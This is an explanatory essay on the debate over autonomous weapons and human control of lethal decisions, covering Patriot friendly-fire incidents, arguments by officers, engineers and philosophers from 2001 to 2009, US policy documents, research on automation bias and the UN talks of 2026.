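The Defense Science Board found that the batteries ran mostly by themselves and that the Army had taught their crews to rely on the software. Such training makes sense for a heavy missile attack, when a crew that stops to question the computer's output may be killed before it finishes. It prepared crews poorly for a month in which almost every aircraft overhead was friendly. Relying on the software may also have made crews think they had less time than they did. A fighter at 250 metres per second would need 100 seconds to cover the 25 km that the missile in the example covers in 36, so a crew that believed a label wrongly identifying the fighter as that missile would have thought it had only 36 seconds to check.

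The published summary does not specify whether a soldier or the computer launched each missile. Knowing this would establish whether people were in the loop or on it, but it might make little other difference. If a soldier fired, he probably did so because the screen showed an incoming missile. He was formally able to refuse, but without a link to other radars he had very little information to justify refusing. According to MIT Technology Review, crews of radar planes were tracking the friendly aircraft and could in theory have told the batteries to hold their fire.

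The Army had drawn a blunter lesson soon after the war. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on a briefing that recommended operating the Patriots manually and said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units." "Autonomous" here probably describes a battery that has lost contact with its headquarters and has to fight alone, which is how air-defence troops use the word. Isolation and automation made each other worse, because a battery on its own had only its own computer to identify what was coming.

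People also made this kind of mistake without relying on a computer. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery that he believed was an enemy missile site. According to Fox News' *patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the battery had mistakenly tracked his fighter, and he bombed its radar in response. He treated a radar signal as proof of an enemy, an error that a Harpy could also make.

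The board recommended more "operator oversight and control", with new software, displays and training to support it. It also wanted the identification system repaired, better links between radars, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The repairs and links matter at least as much as the extra control, because an operator who must approve every shot but sees only a symbol marked as a missile will still approve most of the mistaken shots.

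## Arguments over keeping a human in the loop, 2001 to 2009

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board wanted people to have more control over a weapon that could already fire by itself. But in the same years, American officers, engineers and philosophers were arguing about whether future armed drones and robots should attack without a person's approval. Some thought people would be too slow to make that decision, and some thought machines might make it better. Others thought people should keep the decision however good the machines became.

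### Too fast and too numerous

Thomas Adams, a retired Army officer, predicted in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001) that coming weapons would be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for humans to direct, and would produce more data than anyone could absorb in time to intervene. He expected people to lose direct control of these weapons but keep the broad decisions, such as whether to fight at all. He did not welcome the change, though he thought the armed forces probably could not avoid it.

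Hiring more staff wouldn't help if a missile arrives in 25 seconds, but it could partly address his other reason, the volume of data. If 50 drones each reported a possible target every ten minutes, a report would arrive every 12 seconds on average. A single officer couldn't keep up, but ten officers would have two minutes for each report. People could then keep the decision if the armed forces were willing to pay for the extra officers.

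Adams's forecast also fitted the wars of the following years badly. The Predator's targets were mostly men on foot, cars and buildings, and its crews sometimes waited hours for permission to attack. Speed mattered much more in missile defence, where engineers had already automated the firing. Herr (2015) points out in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* that analysts had predicted since the 1960s that human performance would matter much less in combat, and he considers such reports exaggerated. But the failure of earlier predictions does not prove later ones wrong, and military writers still make Adams's argument. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* uses the word "hyperwar" for a future in which people take almost no part in the decision cycle.

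### The Joint Forces Command study

In 2003 a small team at U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed ideas for all the armed services, studied how to bring this future about in a report titled *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human out of the Loop*. The report is hard to find. A librarian at the U.S. Naval War College (2014) searched for it after the command had closed and found only its number, 03-10. Its argument is known mainly from interviews with Gordon Johnson, who led the team.

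According to AFCEA's *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, the team thought that networked, autonomous robots might be normal in combat by 2025. Commanders would give them broad missions, and the robots would work out the details together within rules of engagement that people had programmed. Johnson said they would not replace humans on the battlefield. Robotic Nation's *Robots on the Battlefield* (2003) quoted an article that went further, describing robots that could take over many or most combat functions. The team's category was broad, though, and included supply vehicles and unarmed reconnaissance aircraft.

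Much of Johnson's case rested on machines being expendable. Military planners generally assume that a unit can no longer fight effectively after losing 35 percent of its strength. A platoon of 40 soldiers would reach that point after 14 casualties, but an enemy would have to destroy every robot in a platoon of 40 robots. In *A New Model Army Soldier Rolls Closer to the Battlefield* (Weiner, 2005), Johnson said of the robots, "They don't forget their orders," and added that they would not care if the one beside them had just been shot.

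A remotely controlled robot is just as expendable as an autonomous one, so expendability is not a reason to remove the operator. Johnson's better argument concerned snipers. He said engineers could already build a machine that located a gunshot to within one metre and fired back in a fraction of a second, which is faster than any operator could approve the shot. Anyone who shot at American troops would die before he could drop his weapon and run.

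The example also shows that an operator is needed to check who fired and who is nearby. Sensors of this kind locate a gunshot, but the person who fired it might be an allied soldier or a shopkeeper defending his shop, or might have a family standing next to him at the window. Johnson's machine gets its advantage by not waiting the several seconds a human operator would need to notice any of this.

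Johnson's conditions were that the robots be at least as good as people for national security, take people out of danger and save money. Asked what would happen if a robot destroyed a school bus when there was a tank nearby, he said the military would not let robots make such decisions until it was confident they could, according to The New York Times' *A New Model Army Soldier Rolls Closer to Battle*. He also said the military's lawyers had found no prohibition on robots making life-or-death decisions.

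### "Men should decide to kill other men"

Major Daniel Davis, an Army cavalry officer, rejected this vision in *Who decides* (Armed Forces Journal, 2007). He did not oppose military robots, and worked on Future Combat Systems, an Army programme that included an armed one. But he called it "delusional" to think that algorithms could make life-and-death decisions within about twelve years, because a machine has no intuition and cannot show mercy.

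Davis argued that mercy had practical value. When enemy soldiers learned that Americans took prisoners, more of them surrendered, which saved lives on both sides. Soldiers who expected a machine to kill them anyway would have less reason to stop fighting.

Colonel Lee Fetterman, who managed training and doctrine for the same programme, accepted that robots could find targets, deliver explosives and assess the results. But he told Davis that "men should decide to kill other men, not machines," and called this a moral imperative.

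Fetterman supported his view with a story from Iraq. His soldiers had just shot two gunmen who were coming out of a walled courtyard, and a squad was preparing to storm it. He could hear women and children wailing inside. He felt sure the fighters were gone, though he had no proof, so he stopped the squad and went in with an interpreter. He found a woman, a toddler and a baby.

The story is good evidence that an experienced officer can see when a standard procedure is about to go wrong. But the danger also came from people, since the squad was about to carry out a practised drill. Fetterman had also heard the children, so he wasn't relying on intuition alone. In Afghanistan he had used a small robot with a camera to look inside buildings before his men entered, which helped them avoid throwing grenades into rooms where there were families. In both cases somebody got a better idea of who was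 inside in time to act on it.

Davis mostly argued that machines could not make the decision well, a claim that better software could weaken. Fetterman said in a single sentence both that robots "cannot" perform the function and that "we should not allow them" to. His claim that they should not be allowed to would still hold even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, but he would then have to explain why a moral rule was worth the extra deaths.

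### Machines that target machines

John Canning, a chief engineer at the Naval Surface Warfare Center, looked for a compromise. In a 2006 briefing, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, he complained that requiring human approval left an operator "welded" to each armed machine, which made the machines too expensive in large numbers and limited their performance.

He proposed that machines identify and destroy enemy weapons by themselves, and that people make the decision whenever the target was a person. The Register (2007) quoted him as saying, "Let machines target other machines, and let men target men." A setting he called "Dial-a-Level" would switch a machine between the two modes.

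One of Canning's robots would search for weapons. If it identified a rifle, for example, it would warn the man holding it, perhaps over a long-range loudspeaker, and might use a non-lethal device to drive him away from the weapon. It would then destroy the rifle, which might kill him if he was still holding it. The robot would record all its sensor data so that its owners could later show whether an enemy had tricked it into killing civilians. Canning's proposal also answered the worry about mercy that Davis raised a year later, because the robot would give the man a chance to surrender.

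Canning argued that the Navy and Army had been using the same principle for decades. His examples included:

- the Captor mine, which listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a homing torpedo
- the Phalanx, a ship's gun that detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles by itself
- Aegis, a ship's air-defence system with a mode that runs from detection to the decision to fire again without human action
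- the Patriot in its automatic mode

In his terms, each aimed at the archer's bow or arrow rather than the archer. He also pointed out that most countries had given up landmines that target people, but anti-tank mines were much less controversial.

The comparison works well for an incoming missile, which has nobody inside it, but less well for the Captor mine, because a submarine has a crew. Canning conceded that people might still die "as a secondary consequence", but "secondary" is a poor description of the deaths of a submarine or tank crew. Although his rule changes what the machine aims at, it may have very little effect on who is killed.

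Targeting weapons rather than people also helps little when a man is carrying a rifle. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor at the University of Sheffield, objected that a robot could not pinpoint a weapon without pinpointing the person using it, and doubted that it could reliably tell a weapon from something else. He gave the example of a little girl who points her ice cream at a robot because she wants to share it.

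Canning's own briefing also departs from the rule. On protecting the robots from attack, he wrote that incoming fire established hostile intent and that the machine should "kill the source". The machine would therefore be targeting a person if the fire came from a man with a rifle.

The law did not require this distinction. Canning quoted an Air Force lawyer, Major Craig Burton, who said that in many situations troops could target either the gun or the person holding it, and that "legally there's no difference". Canning deliberately chose a narrower set of targets than the law allowed. He thought this might overcome some of the political and legal objections to armed autonomous machines, of which the political ones may have been more important.

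### Could software obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued that machines might eventually be trusted with human targets too. He told the New York Times in November 2008 that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can", which he presented as a hypothesis to test. Routledge quotes the line on its page for his book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. According to Communications of the ACM, the Army Research Office gave him $300,000 over three years to survey opinion, design a system and build a prototype. It was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use the system.

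Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article drawn from the book, gives six reasons for his view:

1. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target.
2. It may have better sensors than a person.
3. It has no fear or anger.
4. It need not ignore evidence that contradicts what it expects, as people under stress often do.
5. It can combine information from many sources faster.
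6. In a mixed team, it could watch for crimes by anyone and report them.

The first reason applies just as well to a Predator, whose crew is thousands of miles away and has no need to shoot first, even though people make every decision. A robot could also report crimes without being able to fire, and better sensors can send their pictures to a human. Only the third, fourth and fifth reasons clearly favour letting the machine decide.

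Arkin's evidence about human conduct came from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 percent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents.

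| Survey finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation without knowing how to respond | 28% | 31% |

These figures show that having a human decide is a low standard if the human is exhausted, angry or badly led, but not that a machine would do better. The survey covered troops on the ground, who had lost friends and were in danger themselves, and it did not compare them with drone crews or software. A robot would avoid crimes of anger but could make more mistakes. If angry soldiers wrongly shot one in every 1,000 civilians they met, software that mistook one in every 100 for a fighter and fired would shoot ten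 times as many.

Arkin's design centred on an "ethical governor", a program that sits between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. It checks each proposed shot against rules drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks any that break them. Engineers could put the same kind of check between a human pilot's trigger and a missile, where it would block some unlawful shots without initiating any. This may be the most useful part of the idea, and it doesn't require removing the human from the loop.

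A governor depends on accurate information, so a rule against firing at civilians would not protect a farmer whom the camera software had labelled as a fighter. Arkin listed the recognition of combatants and noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remained, along with turning treaties into something a computer could apply.

### Telling civilians from fighters

That recognition problem was Sharkey's main objection. In articles from 2007 and 2008 he argued that no existing artificial intelligence could reliably distinguish a fighter from a civilian, as the laws of war require. A sensor might detect a human being, but little more.

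Sharkey thought that telling civilians from combatants would take more than cameras. A programmer needs a definition of a civilian, and the law does not supply one that a computer can use. The 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian largely as someone who is not a combatant, and leaves the rest to common sense. A man with a rifle may be an insurgent, a policeman or a shepherd guarding his animals. Soldiers have to judge what he is doing and why, partly from their knowledge of how people behave. Sharkey added that attackers have to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and that there is no formula for doing so.

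Arkin replied that a robot could hold fire when its identification of a target was uncertain, because waiting would put only the robot at risk. This helps only if the software can detect that uncertainty. If it misidentifies a farmer as a combatant and assigns the result high confidence, it will not hold fire.

A few years later, the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher replied differently in *Out of the loop*. They accepted that the law might prohibit some conceivable autonomous weapons outright, but called a complete ban "insupportable" because others would be unlawful only if commanders used them in the wrong way or place. For example, a weapon that cannot recognise civilians might be lawful against warships far out at sea and unlawful in a town.

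Sharkey's argument is therefore very strong against a machine that hunts gunmen in a city, but much weaker against a Phalanx shooting at a missile over open water. Part of it has also aged, because software can now often recognise a person holding a rifle in clear pictures, which he had good reason to doubt in 2007. Software still cannot determine from the rifle alone whose side the person is on, and the strike at Zhawar Kili suggests that human analysts cannot either.

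### Who would be to blame

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that even a capable machine would create a problem of responsibility. He started from the principle that fighting a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He then imagined an autonomous weapon committing an atrocity and asked who could be blamed for it.

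- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the machine would sometimes attack the wrong targets. The more it learns and chooses for itself, the less they can predict or control what it does.
- The commander sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Blaming him for a choice he did not make and could not foresee seems unfair.
- The machine made the choice, but nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense, because it cannot suffer.

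Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. He compared them to child soldiers, who are too independent for an adult to control but not mature enough to bear full responsibility.

The best answer to Sparrow's argument is that the commander is responsible for taking the risk. An officer who fires artillery near a town cannot know where every shell will land, but we can still blame him if the risk was reckless. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought it failed once the weapon was really choosing its own targets, because choosing a target is different from drifting in the wind as a shell does.

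Whether the reply works depends on how predictable the weapon is. A Harpy's crew can foresee fairly well what the weapon will attack, so it seems reasonable to blame the commander for choosing a bad area. Sparrow's argument is much stronger against a machine that learns during a campaign and forms its own plans, but nobody had such a weapon in 2007.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, designed software that would require named people to accept responsibility explicitly before a robot set out with permission to kill. This would make it harder for everyone to deny involvement afterwards. It does not fully answer Sparrow, who asked whether the blame would be fair, because an officer can sign for a machine that he doesn't understand.

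Having a human in the loop also does not guarantee that anyone can assign blame. People made every decision in the 2001 strike on Mullah Omar's convoy, yet senior officers still disagreed years later about who had ordered it.

### The official position

American planning documents from this period left the decision to fire with people, but their reasons differed, and the later documents were less firm about whether people would keep that decision in the future.

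| Document | Who would decide to fire | What kind of statement it was |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon drone roadmap, 2005 | A crew member with "weapons release authority" | A requirement for the design of control stations |
| Army request for research proposals, 2007 | The operator, though researchers should also consider fully autonomous attacks | A goal for technology |
| Pentagon roadmap for unmanned systems, 2009 | A human operator, "for a significant period into the future" | A forecast, with legal and safety questions still open |
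| Air Force plan for unmanned aircraft, 2009 | People increasingly "on the loop" | A long-term plan, subject to decisions by political and military leaders |

The Army's request is the clearest sign that officials saw human approval as provisional. According to *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Arkin and Briggs, 2010), the Army left the final decision to the operator, then asked researchers to consider removing the operator under conditions set by the user. In its plan looking ahead to 2047, the Air Force expected computers to be able to make combat decisions without necessarily needing human input, but said that leaders first had to resolve the legal and ethical questions.

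None of the four was a law. According to Canning's briefing, the law required lawyers to check, before the Pentagon bought a weapon, that it did not cause needless suffering, that troops could direct it at lawful targets, and that no treaty or American law prohibited it. A weapon that fired without a person approving each shot could pass all three tests, as Phalanx and the Patriot had. This agrees with what Johnson said his lawyers had told him.

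Human approval of drone strikes was partly a safety measure and partly a matter of policy, which commanders set through the rules of engagement. It was also technically necessary, because in 2005 the Predator had no software that could choose a target. The Air Force therefore gave up no existing capability by requiring a person to choose.

Some specialists took human involvement for granted. John Reising and Robert Taylor, introducing a task group's study of uninhabited vehicles, claimed that operators "will always be in the loop in some fashion". The phrase "in some fashion" makes this claim almost impossible to disprove. The Defense Science Board's later statement that people supervise every machine "at some level" has the same problem.

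The Pentagon's 2012 directive replaced these scattered statements with a formal policy, but it did not require a human in the loop either. It called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can differ from one weapon to another. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes that phrase alongside a 2013 roadmap that called autonomy "critical to future conflicts".

### Does approval amount to control?

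Nearly everyone in this dispute assumed that a person who must approve an attack also controls it, although psychologists had reason to doubt this before the first armed Predator flew. People tend to accept a computer's advice instead of checking it, a tendency psychologists call "automation bias."

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to fly a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer that warned them when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told this group that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right.

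The computer sometimes failed to give a warning when it should have. Students who had it noticed only 59 percent of these events, while those working without a computer noticed 97 percent. The computer also gave some instructions that the gauges plainly showed were wrong, and the students followed these about 65 percent of the time.

If officers approving strikes behaved in the same way, their approval would prevent some mistakes but fall far short of control. Suppose a program recommends 100 targets and five are wrong. Officers who accepted 65 percent of the wrong ones would approve about three and stop about two.

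Students in a laboratory may take less care than an officer who knows that people will die. But experience alone does not seem to solve the problem. In a related simulator study, Mosier and her colleagues gave professional airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire, and the pilots tended to shut the engine down even though other instruments showed nothing wrong.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot then at MIT, applied this research to weapons. In 2004 she warned that computer advice could bias people making urgent decisions about targets. She also argued that a well-designed screen could act as a "moral buffer" by letting operators feel that the computer is responsible for the killing.

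Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain then measured how many weapons one person could supervise. In an experiment published in 2007, 42 Navy personnel used a simulator to redirect cruise missiles in flight to urgent new targets. Each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. The missiles flew themselves, so the operators only had to decide where to send them. With 16 missiles, the operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had a poorer grasp of what was happening. They also coped badly once they were busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

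This experiment tested workload rather than how readily people accept bad advice, but each problem is likely to make the other worse. If each of 16 missiles needs a decision every four minutes, the operator has 15 seconds for each one and is more likely to accept whatever the computer suggests. Canning wanted to free operators from being tied to a single machine, but the experiment suggests that handling several at once can lead to worse decisions, even when a person still approves every shot.

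People sometimes reject good advice from computers. In experiments by Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues in 2002, people searched photographs for camouflaged soldiers with help from a program that made about half as many mistakes as they did. After seeing the program make some obvious errors, most of them preferred to rely on their own judgement. Officers who did the same might reject correct warnings that a target was civilian. Because people can trust a computer too little as well as too much, a designer cannot count on them to correct its mistakes.

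Predator crews in 2005 avoided most of this because no program recommended targets to them. Their weakness was that everyone relied on the same few people's interpretation of the same video, as in the 2010 attack on an Afghan convoy.

A person who approves targets has real control only if they have enough time, some information that does not come from whoever or whatever proposed the target, and the freedom to refuse without being punished. A system can be described as having a "human in the loop" without meeting any of these conditions.

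### Objections to remote killing

Several well-known objections to drones apply in full to a Predator whose crew chooses every target and guides every missile, because they do not concern who or what makes the decision.

The legal philosopher Paul Kahn argued in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that soldiers may kill each other because each side puts the other at risk. If one side can kill without risk, he thought, it loses that right and has to act more like the police, who may use force only against the guilty. Kahn was thinking of high-altitude bombing as well as new technology. The usual reply is that soldiers have always tried to fight from safety, with bows, artillery and submarines, and that commanders have a duty to protect their own troops. It is hard to see why a Predator pilot in Nevada has less right to fire than the crew of a warship launching cruise missiles from hundreds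 of miles away.

Another worry is that drones make war too easy to start or continue. Johnson made the same observation about robots but counted it as an advantage. He told AFCEA that enemies of the United States relied on the country's horror of casualties, and that it could endure a long conflict better if it was losing only machines. A government that risks fewer of its own people does have less reason to hesitate, and whether that is good depends on the war.

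The third objection is that distance makes killing feel unreal. Arkin described bombing by crews in Nevada as a form of "numbed killing", drawing on writers who argued that people who kill from long range can pretend their victims are not human. The theory fits a bomber crew at 30,000 feet better than a Predator crew, who might watch a man for hours, see the missile hit him and then study the bodies.

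A later Air Force survey of 1,084 drone operators, published by Wayne Chappelle and colleagues in 2014, found that 4.3 percent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That was lower than the 10 to 18 percent usually reported among troops returning from deployment, but high enough to indicate that the work doesn't leave every operator numb. The survey doesn't show how distance affected the decision to fire.

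Comparing the Predator with the Phalanx is one way to separate the dispute over distance from the dispute over autonomy. People made the Predator's decisions from a safe distance, while the Phalanx makes decisions automatically but protects a ship with sailors on board.

| Objection | Human-controlled Predator | Phalanx on a crewed ship |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers are in no danger | Applies | Does not apply |
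| War becomes too easy | Applies | Hardly applies |
| Distance dulls the people who kill | May apply | Hardly applies |
| Software may misidentify the target | Does not apply | Applies |
| Nobody may be fairly to blame | Applies only if the chain of command is unclear | May apply |

Someone could therefore consistently oppose Predator strikes and accept the Phalanx, or the reverse. Kahn would still object if a human stayed in the loop, and Sharkey would still object if the Predator's pilot sat in the cockpit but a computer chose the targets.

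### The United Nations talks

The dispute over autonomous weapons moved to the United Nations in the 2010s. Governments have discussed them in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains that the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule.

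UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted governments to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The treaty's review conference that November was the last obvious chance. A group of government experts had agreed on possible elements of an agreement, but not on whether it should be legally binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding text. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

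The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts have two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross said governments had missed an opportunity and urged them to act on a resolution that 163 states had supported in a General Assembly committee the month before.

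The compromise is a small advance, because the experts now have instructions to produce a text. But the consensus rule still applies, so the three opponents can block a treaty in 2028. Supporters could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but countries that build the weapons would probably stay out.

Current proposals still resemble the earlier arguments. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The first ban would address much of Sparrow's problem. The second is close to a rule Canning suggested, though his aim was to make autonomous weapons acceptable enough to use in large numbers. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants similar bans, including one on weapons that humans cannot "meaningfully" control.

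Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes the weapons under discussion in much the same way as the Pentagon's 2012 directive defines autonomous weapons. Rules for such weapons would therefore cover the Harpy but not the Predator of 2005.
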